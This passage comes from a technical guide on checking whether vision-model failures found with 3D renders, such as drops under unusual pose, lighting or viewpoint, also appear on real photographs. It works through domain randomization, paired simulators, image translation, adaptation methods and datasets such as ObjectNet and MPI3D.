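The tester can also estimate the drop in an untried renderer. If the drops in n renderers have mean m and standard deviation s, and roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval is m ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where t is 4.30 for three renderers. For pose, s is 2 and the interval runs from 8 to 28 points. For gloss, s is 16 and the interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Six renderers with the same spread would narrow the pose interval to between 12 and 24 points.

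The same interval applies to photographs only if they differ from renders no more than renders differ from one another. They may differ more, because renderers can share a flaw. Two programs that load the same 3D model of a bus will both show its blank underside, and two that use the same library of lights will share any mistakes in it. The drop will then be similar in every renderer because of the shared flaw rather than a real shortcut. The tester should therefore replace the 3D models as well as the program, preferably with models from a different maker.

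The 2018 pose search by Alcorn and colleagues included a modest check of this kind, comparing the classifier's accuracy under bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, the largest difference between any two lightings was 2.29 percentage points. They concluded that lighting doesn't change the basic result, which is fair because accuracy was very low in all three. But with a median accuracy of only 3.09%, there was little room for a larger difference. The wrong labels are more informative. The team listed each object's 50 most frequent labels under each lighting, and for the median object, 47.1% of all the labels on the three lists appeared on every one. Lighting therefore considerably affected which mistakes the classifier made, even though the renderer and 3D models stayed the same.

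Changing renderers also takes more work than loading the same file into another program. Alcorn and colleagues used a second renderer for some experiments, and the same light settings looked different in it, so they had to match the lighting by eye. They also had to divide the surfaces into smaller triangles by hand, about 15 times as many on average, because the second renderer didn't do this automatically.

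### Random settings in training and in testing

A tester can also have one program choose its settings at random, instead of comparing a few programs. This method, called domain randomization, became popular for training robots. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on renders to locate a geometric object on a table, then used it with a real webcam without further training. Each training image had new object positions, textures and lights, a slightly different camera, and up to ten distracting objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, and the renders were not meant to look realistic. The idea was that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat the real world as another variation.

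The network's average error on 480 real images was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the simulated training data. A robot using two of the most reliable detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Performance fell sharply when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving out the distracting objects raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

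*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains the method as minimizing an average loss. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

L = E[ℓ(f(o(x, e)), y)],

where x is what matters for the task, such as the object's position, and e is everything that doesn't, such as its texture. The renderer turns both into an image o(x, e), the network f makes a prediction from it, and ℓ measures the prediction's error against the correct answer y. The average runs over random values of x and e. Since e has no bearing on y, training encourages the network to ignore it.

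A test uses the same random settings, but the network doesn't learn from them. If A(θ, e) is the fixed model's accuracy with the factor at value θ and the other settings at e, the drop for one setting is

Δ(e) = A(θ₀, e) − A(θ₁, e).

The tester uses the same random setting for the baseline and the changed condition, so a dark scene, for example, affects both. The average of Δ(e) estimates the factor effect, and its spread shows how much the effect depends on the renderer's settings. If accuracy falls by a similar amount in nearly every setting, no single light or material can be the cause. Testing this way takes far fewer settings than training does. If the drops have a standard deviation of 15 points, averaging over 50 random settings gives a standard error of about 2 points.

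The range of settings also has to be different. Tobin and colleagues could use absurd textures because the network was supposed to learn to ignore them. A model trained on photographs has had no such training, and may fail to recognize a checkered mug on a checkered table in every pose. The drop would then be close to zero, even if pose matters a great deal. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually start by building a realistic simulator and calibrating it, so that the random versions cover the variation found in reality. In a test, the settings should stay within that variation. The tester can vary a mug's glaze among colours that real mugs have, but a random pattern would introduce a second factor, because many classifiers use surface patterns to recognize objects.

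*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes domain randomization, which changes the settings before rendering, from data augmentation, which changes the finished image. Adding blur or noise to a finished render won't show whether the renderer drew a shadow incorrectly, because the same shadow remains in every version. The tester has to move the light and render the scene again.

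### Keeping the failures on which two simulators agree

To decide which individual failures are worth investigating, a tester can render each scene in two programs and keep the scenes on which the model fails both times. Suppose that 10 of 100 scenes expose a real weakness and cause failures with both renderers. Each renderer also causes false failures on 18 of the other 90 scenes. With one renderer, 10 of 28 failures are real, or 36%. If the two renderers cause false failures independently, only about 4 false failures remain, and 74% of the remaining failures are real. But if half of each renderer's false failures come from a flaw they share, 10 remain and the real share is 50%. If all of them come from shared flaws, the comparison removes none.

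Most of the evidence comes from driving tests, because companies often rely on general-purpose simulators that don't represent their own vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. It cites findings that results for the same driver-assistance system can differ between simulators and between runs of the same simulator. A tester should therefore first repeat some tests in one simulator to see how much the results vary when no software changes.

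Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call two simulators used in this way "digital siblings". They tested three networks that steer a car from camera images (Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) in BeamNG, which simulates a vehicle that can deform, and Udacity, which treats it as rigid. The procedure had four steps:

1. In each simulator, an evolutionary search generated roads on which the network drove badly.
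2. The team ran each simulator's roads in the other simulator too.
3. They grouped roads with a similar number of turns and similar curvature, and calculated how often the car left its lane in each group.
4. They multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group.

The product is high only if both rates are high. For example, on one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero.

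The team then ran all the roads in a third simulator, which models in detail a 1:16 scale car called the Donkey Car. The table gives the correlation between failure rates in this simulator and those in each of the first two, or the first two combined. "Translated" means that a neural network made the images look like photographs of the real car's track, in both training and testing.

| Driving network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Pair |
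|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Translated | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The pair had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but its average of 0.55 was barely above BeamNG's 0.54. Udacity averaged 0.47. The method's main benefit may be that a tester who doesn't know which simulator is better avoids relying on the worse one. When the measure was how far the car drifted from the centre of the lane instead of how often it failed, BeamNG alone correlated better with the Donkey Car simulator than the pair did.

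These results also provide little evidence about rendering. Biagiola and colleagues trained the networks on images from all three simulators, so none of them looked unfamiliar. They also used the same simple scene in every simulator, a two-lane road with white and yellow lines on a green plane. The disagreements therefore probably came more from how the vehicles moved than from how the images looked. The benchmark was also a simulator rather than the physical car, although earlier work had found that networks steered similarly in both.

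Multiplying the failure rates also discards any failure that only one simulator can produce. If BeamNG can't reproduce low sun on a wet road, a real failure in those conditions will appear only in the other simulator, and the product will be zero. Agreement between simulators is a reasonable way to choose which failures to investigate first, but a failure that appears in only one may still be real.

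### Making renders look like photographs

A generative model can change the look of a render while, ideally, keeping its content the same. If the vision model still fails on the translated image, the original synthetic look is less likely to be the cause, provided that the translation worked and the object is still recognizable.

Earlier translators were mostly generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that this training doesn't guarantee that the translation preserves vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs. CycleGAN, which Biagiola and colleagues used, therefore also translates each image back and penalizes differences from the original. But a translator that turned every pavement into a dirt road, and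 every dirt road back into a pavement, would still pass this check.

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, can make similar substitutions. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) also tests the opposite direction, from real images to a simulated look. It reports that the translation preserved the scene's geometry and meaning, but the translated images contain new lane markings, a dirt texture in place of a pavement, tall dry grass in place of a mown lawn, and simulated trees in place of real ones. Some of these changes may be what the user wants, but new lane markings change the task in a test of lane keeping.

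*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to control what a diffusion model changes in a simulator image. The first edits the whole image according to a written instruction. The second, inpainting, keeps the road exactly as the simulator drew it and generates everything around it. The third starts with inpainting and then refines the whole image, guided by the edges in the original. A separate network marks the road in the images before and after the change, and the system rejects the new image if the two road shapes differ too much. The share of valid images ranged from 52% to 99%, and inpainting did best.

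Inpainting is safe because it leaves the road unchanged, but this also limits its use for diagnosis, since the road still looks rendered and is the part of the image that matters most for lane keeping. Refinement changes the road's appearance too, but risks changing its shape. The automatic check covers only the road, so it could miss a pedestrian disappearing from the pavement.

Diffusion models take seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained a faster network to imitate them and used it while the simulated car was driving. In 108 simulations with new weather and surroundings, four lane-keeping systems failed 600 times, 20 times as often as with the simulator's own conditions. The team wanted to test more conditions rather than make the simulator more realistic, and we can't tell from the number of failures alone how many came from the new conditions and how many from the generated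 images. A tester can separate the two by also translating the ordinary scene without changing its weather or location. Like the Mixed-Same images described earlier, this control has the artifacts but not the change of interest.

Unusual poses may be especially hard to translate. A translator trained on photographs of upright buses may redraw an overturned one as a shed or a lorry. This would create an interaction between pose and translation, because the translator would damage the content more in one pose than in the other. People who haven't seen the originals should therefore label the translated images before the tester runs the vision model on them.

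A realistic image isn't sufficient evidence either. In *Boosting Visual Fidelity in Driving Simulations through Diffusion Models*, Bu and Yasuda (2024) restyled the view in a driving simulator almost in real time and tested it with human drivers, for whom a realistic appearance is a sensible goal. For automated driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a difference between simulation and reality doesn't by itself ensure that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

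### Training on baseline renders

The second option is to adapt the model and leave the renders unchanged. The tester trains the model a little further on baseline renders until R₀ is close to P₀, then varies the factor. This should reduce the rendering gap without training the model on changes in the factor. It can't correct for a flaw that appears only when the factor changes, such as a badly made underside that is hidden while the bus is upright.

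Ruiz and colleagues did this to check their comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin. They trained all the networks for 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, on the simulated objects in their standard pose under one bright lighting setup. The learning rates were low, so each step changed the networks only slightly. They then turned the objects through a full circle, as in the original experiment, and again found that ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin did.

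This partly answers the earlier objection that rendering may have left Swin with smaller margins. If the extra training gave both families comfortable margins on upright objects, a difference in margins at baseline cannot explain ConvNeXt's lead. But the check covered only rotation, so the objection still applies to the results for object size and camera height. The networks also trained on the objects used in the test. If each of the 92 objects contributed one image, memorizing them would have been easy.

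The one result that changed was that some of the small ConvNeXt networks now failed badly when the object faced directly away from the camera. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that these networks had become too dependent on features visible in the standard pose. A network adapted using only images of the front of a microwave can lose what it had learned about the back. So the adaptation itself may have caused the weakness that the experiment was supposed to measure.

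Two checks help detect whether adapting the model has made it depend on pose. The tester can repeat the sweep after, for instance, 1, 3, 10 and 30 epochs. If the drop shrinks at first and then grows again while baseline accuracy hardly changes, the later training is probably creating a dependence on pose. The tester can also train a second copy of the model on the same number of baseline photographs. If that copy becomes equally sensitive to pose, the cause is the narrow choice of views, not the renders.

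A more basic objection is that the adapted model isn't the one in use. If the drop disappears after adaptation, the original model may still fail on real overturned buses, because the extra training may have improved how the adapted model handles pose as well as renders. Running the adapted model on the original baseline photographs gives some idea of how far it has changed, but even if its accuracy there is the same, it may behave differently on unusual views. The adapted model can therefore help explain a failure, but the tester shouldn't report its accuracy as the deployed model's.

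### Training on the failures themselves

Alcorn and colleagues asked instead whether a network could learn the poses that had caused failures. They added 30 classes to ImageNet, one for each of their 3D objects, and filled each with 1,300 renders that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. They trained an AlexNet on the enlarged set and tested it on a million random poses of each object. They also tested it on seven new 3D objects from the same categories as seven of the originals. They counted an answer as correct if it was the original ImageNet class or the corresponding new one. The table gives median error rates, with ordinary AlexNet in the first column. Confident errors are those the network gave a probability of at least 70%.

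| Objects and errors | Ordinary AlexNet | Trained on failed poses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training objects, all errors | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| 7 new objects, all errors | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| 30 training objects, confident errors | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| 7 new objects, confident errors | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The low error rate on the training objects means that most of these renders contained enough information to tell the 30 objects apart, but not that the network had learned to recognize buses from every side. As Alcorn and colleagues point out, all the new images had a grey background, so the network could have used grey to rule out the 1,000 original classes and then chosen among the 30 objects by colour or some other simple feature. Guessing among 30 classes would give an error rate of 96.7%, so the 89.2% error rate on the new objects is only a little better than chance.

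The result for new objects suggests that adapting a network to the renderer's look isn't enough to solve the problem. The network had trained on 39,000 renders with the same background and still failed on most renders of new objects. But the training set had only one 3D model per category, and the team tested the new objects only in random poses. The network might also have failed on a new bus standing upright, in which case the problem would be the unfamiliar bus rather than the strange pose. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to train on several 3D models per category and test new ones in both ordinary and unusual poses.

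### Changing less of the model

A tester who wants to stay closer to the deployed model can leave nearly all of it unchanged. An image classifier usually turns the image x into a list of features φ(x) and then gives class c the score

s_c(x) = w_c·φ(x) + b_c,

where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant called the bias. The earlier example, in which rendering shifted every image's features by the same vector δ, has a simple remedy here. The shift changes the score of class c by w_c·δ, so subtracting that amount from b_c restores the original score. For an ImageNet classifier, this means adjusting 1,000 numbers and leaving millions of others alone.

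Real rendering gaps are unlikely to be that uniform. The next step up is to train a new final layer, which replaces the weights w_c as well as the biases. The deployed model's features don't change, so if the new layer still fails on overturned buses, the features may be the cause. But a layer trained only on upright objects can still learn to depend on features that are visible only from the front. The new layer should keep all of the original classes, with some photographs to represent those that have no renders. Otherwise, the task becomes easier because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

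Another option requires no labels. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature a inside the network:

a′ = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance in the training images, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on photographs, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on renders. With the old values, the rescaled feature is centred on 1 instead of 0 (before γ and β apply) and varies half as much as it should. The tester can run baseline renders through the network and recalculate μ and σ² without changing anything else. Tobin and colleagues mention using such statistics to adapt a model as one established alternative to their method.

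The tester has to calculate these values from baseline renders only and then keep them fixed, because recalculating them for each pose could cancel part of the change that the sweep is supposed to measure. The baseline renders also need varied content. A set showing only mugs on grey backgrounds would adapt the network to mugs and grey backgrounds as well as to the renderer. The method doesn't work on networks that have no stored values to replace, such as ConvNeXt and Swin, which use layer normalization and so calculate the mean and variance from each image separately.

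Small adjustments like these can't compensate for a large gap, but if one of them brings R₀ up to P₀, the tester has less reason to retrain the whole model. Light fine-tuning in simulation has also brought the sensitivity profiles of some robot policies closer to reality, as a later section discusses. If the drop is similar in every renderer but disappears after a small adjustment, the renders probably share a look that shrinks the model's margins. If the drop remains even after the adjustment, the vision model may have a real weakness, but a fault in the 3D model could produce the same result. The tester needs photographs of the real object to tell which it is.

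## Checking against photographs taken under controlled conditions

A controlled-capture dataset consists of photographs taken to a plan that sets or records factors such as pose, background or lighting. An existing dataset can supply both P₀ and P₁, the real-photograph half of the difference-in-differences, without a new photo session. Most of these datasets show things that people have at home or can walk around, so they are more useful for mugs and chairs than for overturned buses.

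### Choosing a dataset

The photographs should cover the values of the factor at which the model failed on renders. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes a suitable set for object size. An operator held objects in front of a robot's camera and moved them toward and away from it. In a separate sequence, the operator turned the objects at a constant speed with the same side facing the camera. An ImageNet network failed mostly when the object was far away and so looked small. Because each sequence was meant to change only one factor, a tester could render the same movement and compare how often the model fails at each object size in the renders and the photographs.

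A class name should also mean the same thing in the photographs as in the model's training data. Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, includes sofas in its "bench" class. ImageNet's "bench" class covers only park benches, so a tester who missed the difference would count correctly recognized sofas as errors. The list of classes the model can choose from has to match too. The robot researchers scored ImageNet networks with only the 11 classes in their test as possible answers, and then with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was much lower with all 1,000, both on their own images and on ImageNet's.

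Independence is harder to achieve, because in ordinary photographs the factor rarely varies separately from everything else that affects accuracy. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, the 2022 study mentioned earlier, Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested networks on rendered objects that were rotated, shrunk, or both. For most networks, accuracy after both changes was close to the product of the accuracies after each change alone. If rotation leaves 60% of answers correct and shrinking leaves 70%, the two together leave about 42%. So if photographs of tilted objects also tend to show them smaller, the tester may measure 42% and blame the tilt for all of the loss. Before using a dataset, the tester should check whether the baseline photographs and the others differ in average object size, clutter or lighting.

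### Cutting the sweep down to the range of the photographs

Renders can show a mug at any angle, but photographs usually cover a narrower range and cover it unevenly. The tester can correct for this in four steps:

1. Divide the factor into bins, such as 45-degree ranges of tilt.
2. Work out which bin each photograph belongs to, from the dataset's records or by eye.
3. Discard the bins that contain few or no photographs.
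4. Average the accuracy on renders over the remaining bins, weighting each by its share of the photographs.

If q_b is the share of photographs in bin b and R_b is the accuracy on renders in that bin, the matched accuracy is

R₁ = Σ q_b R_b.

This table gives an invented example for a model that recognizes 90% of the upright renders:

| Tilt | Share of renders | Share of photographs | Accuracy on renders |
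|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45° | 25% | 90% | 84% |
| 45° to 90° | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 90° to 135° | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 135° to 180° | 25% | 0% | 56% |

Over the full sweep, accuracy on renders averages 60%, a drop of 30 points. When the renders are weighted to match the photographs, accuracy averages 81%, a drop of 9 points. If accuracy on the photographs also fell by 9 points, the drop measured on renders would be accurate over the range that could be checked. A tester who compared the unweighted 30-point drop on renders with the 9-point drop on photographs would wrongly conclude that rendering tripled the effect.

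The matched comparison does not test tilts beyond 90 degrees, and it may test the bin from 45 to 90 degrees only weakly. If there are 200 tilted photographs, only 20 fall in that bin, which gives a 95% interval of about ±22 points at 50% accuracy. The tester should report each bin as well as the average, because a large interaction in a rare bin would hardly change the average.

### ObjectPose and the videos of real objects

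Abbas and Deny made this kind of comparison but did not match the range. To render their dataset, ObjectPose, they set 3D models of 17 objects upright and rotated each about one axis at a time in two-degree steps. They showed each object on two photographic backgrounds and a plain grey one. Turning the objects more than 10 degrees from upright lowered the accuracy of 38 networks by 29.5 points on average.

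For the real half, they took 1,000 video frames from CO3D for each of ten classes, after removing videos that didn't fit ImageNet's definitions. On average, the networks scored only 5.2 points lower on these frames than on photographs of the same classes from ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

The gap of about 24 points between the two figures doesn't show how much the renders exaggerate the effect of unusual poses, because the two datasets differ in both poses and objects. Abbas and Deny suggest that the people who filmed the videos may not have captured all the unusual views in ObjectPose, and the design of the two datasets supports this. The people filming walked in a circle around the object, so a toilet or a parking meter would have stayed upright throughout. Abbas and Deny deliberately left out rotations that produce ordinary views, such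 as turning their truck about its vertical axis, which would have looked much like walking around it. More than half of their unusual-pose images show the object turned by over 90 degrees. The two datasets also have at most two classes in common, benches and bicycles.

The 5.2-point figure is a rough estimate, because the baseline photographs show different objects and come from different photographers. The same networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although both sets show mostly ordinary views, so two collections of photographs can easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to pose. The figure could also understate the loss caused by pose, since each video frame shows one centred object and may be easier in other respects. Frames that show the same object from its usual side would make a better baseline.

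The renders may still be inaccurate. Abbas and Deny tried about 30 3D models and kept those that a ResNet-50 recognized more than 90% of the time when upright. All the networks then did better on the upright renders than on ImageNet, which left more room for their accuracy to drop. The 3D models came from a public website and may have poorly modelled undersides. Two of the three CLIP models stayed close to their ImageNet accuracy on the videos and the upright renders, but did worse on the rotated renders. A general weakness on synthetic images can't explain that pattern, but the harder poses or an interaction between pose and rendering could.

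To choose between these explanations, a tester could render benches, toasters and bicycles from the camera positions in the videos. If accuracy fell by about 5 points, the narrower range of views would explain most of the discrepancy. If it fell by 25 or 30 points, the rendering itself would be adding to the drop.

The tester would still need photographs of objects in extreme poses, but software can produce some of them by rotating ordinary photographs within the image plane. Abbas and Deny did this with renders and filled the corners with grey, so a tester could treat photographs the same way and compare the drop in accuracy on photographs with the drop on renders. For most networks, rotating the object within the image plane was only slightly less harmful than rotating it about another axis, so this simple test covers a relevant kind of failure. It is less useful for a network such as Noisy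 Student EfficientNet, whose training included rotated images. For other rotations, somebody has to turn the object and photograph it again, because software cannot show a side that the original photograph did not capture, such as the underside of a toaster.

### Circling an object in renders and photographs

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) better matches the range of views between renders and photographs. Its renders show 8,200 household products from Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO), each from 72 directions around a full circle. Its photographs come from CO3D, whose videos also circle the object. The paper tests nine foundation models, which are large networks that turn an image into features for many tasks.

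The team looked for views at which a small movement of the camera changes the features a lot. If f(v) is the list of features for view v, and N(v) is the set of nearby views, the instability score is the average distance

ins(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)),

where the sum runs over the views u in N(v) and d is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The team called a view unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that model and dataset. They then used clustering to split the unstable views into two groups. Accidental views hide the object's three-dimensional shape, as when the camera sees a painting exactly edge-on. The rest are out-of-distribution views, which the team believes were rare in training.

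Finally, the team trained a single new layer on each model's features to name the object, separately for renders and photographs, and tested it on objects it hadn't seen. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost relative to stable views. SAM here is an image classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimization, not the better-known segmentation model.

| Model | Out-of-distribution, renders | Out-of-distribution, photographs | Accidental, renders | Accidental, photographs |
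|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 15.7 | 3.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 10.7 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| DeiT III | 18.4 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| DINO | 14.0 | 13.3 | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| DINOv2 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 21.5 |
| DreamSim | 11.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| MAE | 4.3 | 3.7 | 23.0 | 27.5 |
| SAM | 16.3 | 20.1 | 28.0 | 29.8 |
| SigLip | 14.1 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| Mean | 13.7 | 9.6 | 23.5 | 22.5 |

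For accidental views, the average loss is nearly the same on renders and photographs. This is reassuring about the renderer but less informative about the models, because these views may cause the loss by hiding information. For out-of-distribution views, which are more relevant to fragility, the average loss is 4 points larger on renders than on photographs, and for CLIP and SigLip the gap exceeds 10 points.

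The size of those differences depends on the scale, as in the earlier example of the mug on its side. SigLip was right on 99.9% of photographs from stable views and 99.1% from out-of-distribution views, so its accuracy barely changed, but its error rate rose sixfold. On renders, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 81.8%, and its error rate rose between four and five times. In log-odds, the renders did not exaggerate the effect, since the average loss across the nine models for out-of-distribution views was 1.5 on renders and 1.8 on photographs.

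This is the best evidence here that viewpoint failures on renders have counterparts in photographs, but the match is far from exact. The renders and photographs show different objects, from 103 classes in ABO and 50 in CO3D. The new layers had also adapted to each kind of image, so the test doesn't show how a model trained only on photographs would respond to renders. In some unstable video frames, the image was blurred or something briefly blocked the view, which would increase the loss on photographs for reasons other than viewpoint. The models' own features also determined which views counted as unstable. The models agreed fairly well about accidental views but hardly at all about out-of-distribution ones, where two models' sets overlapped by only 12% on average.

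The results also help explain Abbas and Deny's small average loss on the videos. If a network's accuracy falls by 22 points on 3% of a video's frames and is unchanged on the rest, its average accuracy falls by less than one point. An average over a whole walk around the object can hide serious failures at a few angles. The 2025 results for DINOv3 and similar models in the first section suggest that newer encoders still have difficulty with viewpoint.

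### ObjectNet

Walking around an object doesn't turn it upside down, so Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to pose and photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app gave each worker three randomly chosen instructions:

- **Background:** a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom.
- **Viewpoint:** from above, from the side, or at 45 degrees.
- **Rotation:** one of 50 orientations of the object.

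An animation showed workers a box turning into the required position, and an outline of the box then appeared over the camera view as a guide. The team avoided showing pictures of the object itself so that workers wouldn't look for one particular design. Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. The kept photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

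On those 113 classes, six ImageNet networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The networks date from 2012 (AlexNet) to 2018, so the drop is a poor guide to how a current model will do, and a tester should run the model in question on the photographs. The dataset's licence forbids training on them, and each has a one-pixel red border that the tester must remove before testing.

#### How much of the drop came from cropping and labels

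In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) argues that most ImageNet photographs show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show a whole scene. A "wrong" answer may therefore name something else in the photograph, as with the dining table in Ruiz and colleagues' renders. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 photographs from the classes the two datasets share, then ran networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the full photographs. In Borji's own tests, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

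When Borji used his own code for both the full photographs and the boxes, scores were 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. His scores for the full photographs were lower than the original ones, possibly because he didn't average the networks' answers over several altered copies of each image. Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop leaves 25 to 35. Even if the improvement is about 30 points, Borji's most generous assumption, a gap of at least 15 remains. He concludes that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet even after cropping.

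Cropping doesn't isolate the effect of clutter, because it also makes the object larger and removes context that might have helped. Borji took the ImageNet scores from the original paper, so he cropped only one side of the comparison. A tester should crop photographs and renders to the same kind of box around the object.

Wrong labels probably explain much less. Borji found some, including photographs labelled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and listed classes that are easy to confuse, such as sandals and running shoes, but he gave no error rate. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in the scenes with about 95% accuracy, which would be impossible if a large share of the labels were wrong. But naming everything in a scene is easier than giving the one label that counts, so this test doesn't rule out ambiguous labels.

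This dispute matters less for testing renders, because it concerns the difference between ObjectNet and ImageNet, which includes the effects of clutter, cameras, particular objects and everything else that differs between the two collections. The tester needs to compare rotations within ObjectNet. If clutter is equally common at every rotation, its effect largely cancels in that comparison, as a constant rendering gap does.

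The large drop on ObjectNet also suggests that the baseline measurements in *3DB* may depend heavily on the choice of photographs. The large gap *3DB* reports for pitchers depended on a ResNet-18 recognizing 52% of the pitchers in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues' ResNet-152 recognized fewer than 5% of the real pitchers in ObjectNet. The networks differ, and ObjectNet shows pitchers at odd angles, but choosing different photographs could still change the apparent gap for this class by more than 40 points.

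#### Measuring the effect of each factor

Barbu and colleagues also report differences within ObjectNet for ResNet-152: about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. To get these figures, they ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged over the classes.

Ranking the conditions this way creates a gap even when a factor has no effect, because one room will always come first and another last by chance. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. At ResNet-152's accuracy of about 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms, and about 9 or 10 points between the best and worst of three viewpoints. Most of the reported effect of background could therefore be noise, while the effect of viewpoint is probably real but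 smaller than 15 points. The paper's further claim that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels under the best conditions has the same weakness.

A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the conditions to compare in advance, such as upright and upside down. If the worst rotation differs between classes, the tester can find it for each class using half of the photographs and measure the drop on the other half.

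The random instructions make ObjectNet's factors much more independent than those in ordinary photographs, but they don't guarantee independence. The team discarded about 48% of the photographs, often because a worker had photographed a screen or used the wrong room. Some objects are hard to balance in an unusual pose, so workers propped them up or held them. Borji notes that hands hide part of the object in many photographs. If hands appear more often in difficult rotations, some of the drop in accuracy attributed to rotation comes from the hands. The tester should mark the photographs that show hands and repeat the comparison without them.

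The workers could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees. Bins for a matched sweep should therefore be considerably wider than that, and the tester should add random errors of the same size to the rendered rotations. The renders also have to reproduce the camera's viewpoint, because rotation alone doesn't determine what is visible. A mug tipped towards a camera at the side shows its open top, as does an upright mug seen from above.

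### Seven factors in renders and photographs

In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), Gondal and colleagues removed most of these uncertainties by having a robot arm move the objects. They 3D-printed simple shapes and photographed them inside a closed box with fixed lights. The resulting dataset, MPI3D, varies seven factors:

| Factor | Number of values |
|---|---|
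| Object colour | 6 |
| Object shape | 6 |
| Object size | 2 |
| Camera height | 3 |
| Background colour | 3 |
| Rotation of the arm about a vertical axis | 40 |
| Rotation of the arm about a horizontal axis | 40 |

The team photographed all 1,036,800 combinations, so no factor is correlated with any other. They then rendered each combination in a realistic version and a toy version. The realistic version used ray tracing, the design files for the actual equipment, and materials and camera positions adjusted by hand to match reference photographs. The toy version was deliberately simple. Every photograph has two matching renders, so nobody needs to estimate a pose or reweight the sweep.

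The team used the data to study representation learning, not to test classifiers. They trained 270 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into ten numbers and then try to rebuild the image from them. Ideally, each number would represent a single factor, such as the object's colour. The 270 networks covered every combination of six methods, five settings per method, three random starts and the three datasets.

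Networks trained on renders did poorly on photographs. Those trained on the toy images could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on realistic renders usually reproduced the background colour, the camera height and the position of the arm, but often got the object wrong, even when the renders looked almost identical to the photographs. The object takes up few pixels, so a network can reconstruct most of the picture accurately while getting the object wrong.

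The choice of method and settings transferred better. The team picked the combination that did best on renders and compared it, on photographs, with one picked at random. The chosen combination won 72% of the time when picked using the realistic renders and 78% when picked using the toy ones, compared with 50% if renders had been no help. The six-point difference isn't enough to conclude that simple images are better for choosing a model, because there were only 30 combinations and the team gives no margin of error for it.

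These experiments are weak evidence about how far to trust a sweep. They ran in the opposite direction from a sweep, and they measured how well a network separates the factors, which may have little to do with whether a deployed classifier recognizes a mug.

For a much more direct test, a tester could train a classifier to recognize the six shapes in the dataset's photographs, holding out some combinations of the factors, and run it on the held-out photographs and both sets of matching renders. This would give the rendering gap and the difference-in-differences for six factors, with shape as the label. It would also show whether the realistic renderer reduces the interactions or only the baseline gap. The results would apply to plain cubes and cones under steady light, so if the model failed on a glossy mug or a bus with a detailed underside, the tester would still have to photograph something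 closer to that object.

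## Rebuilding the scene and photographing it

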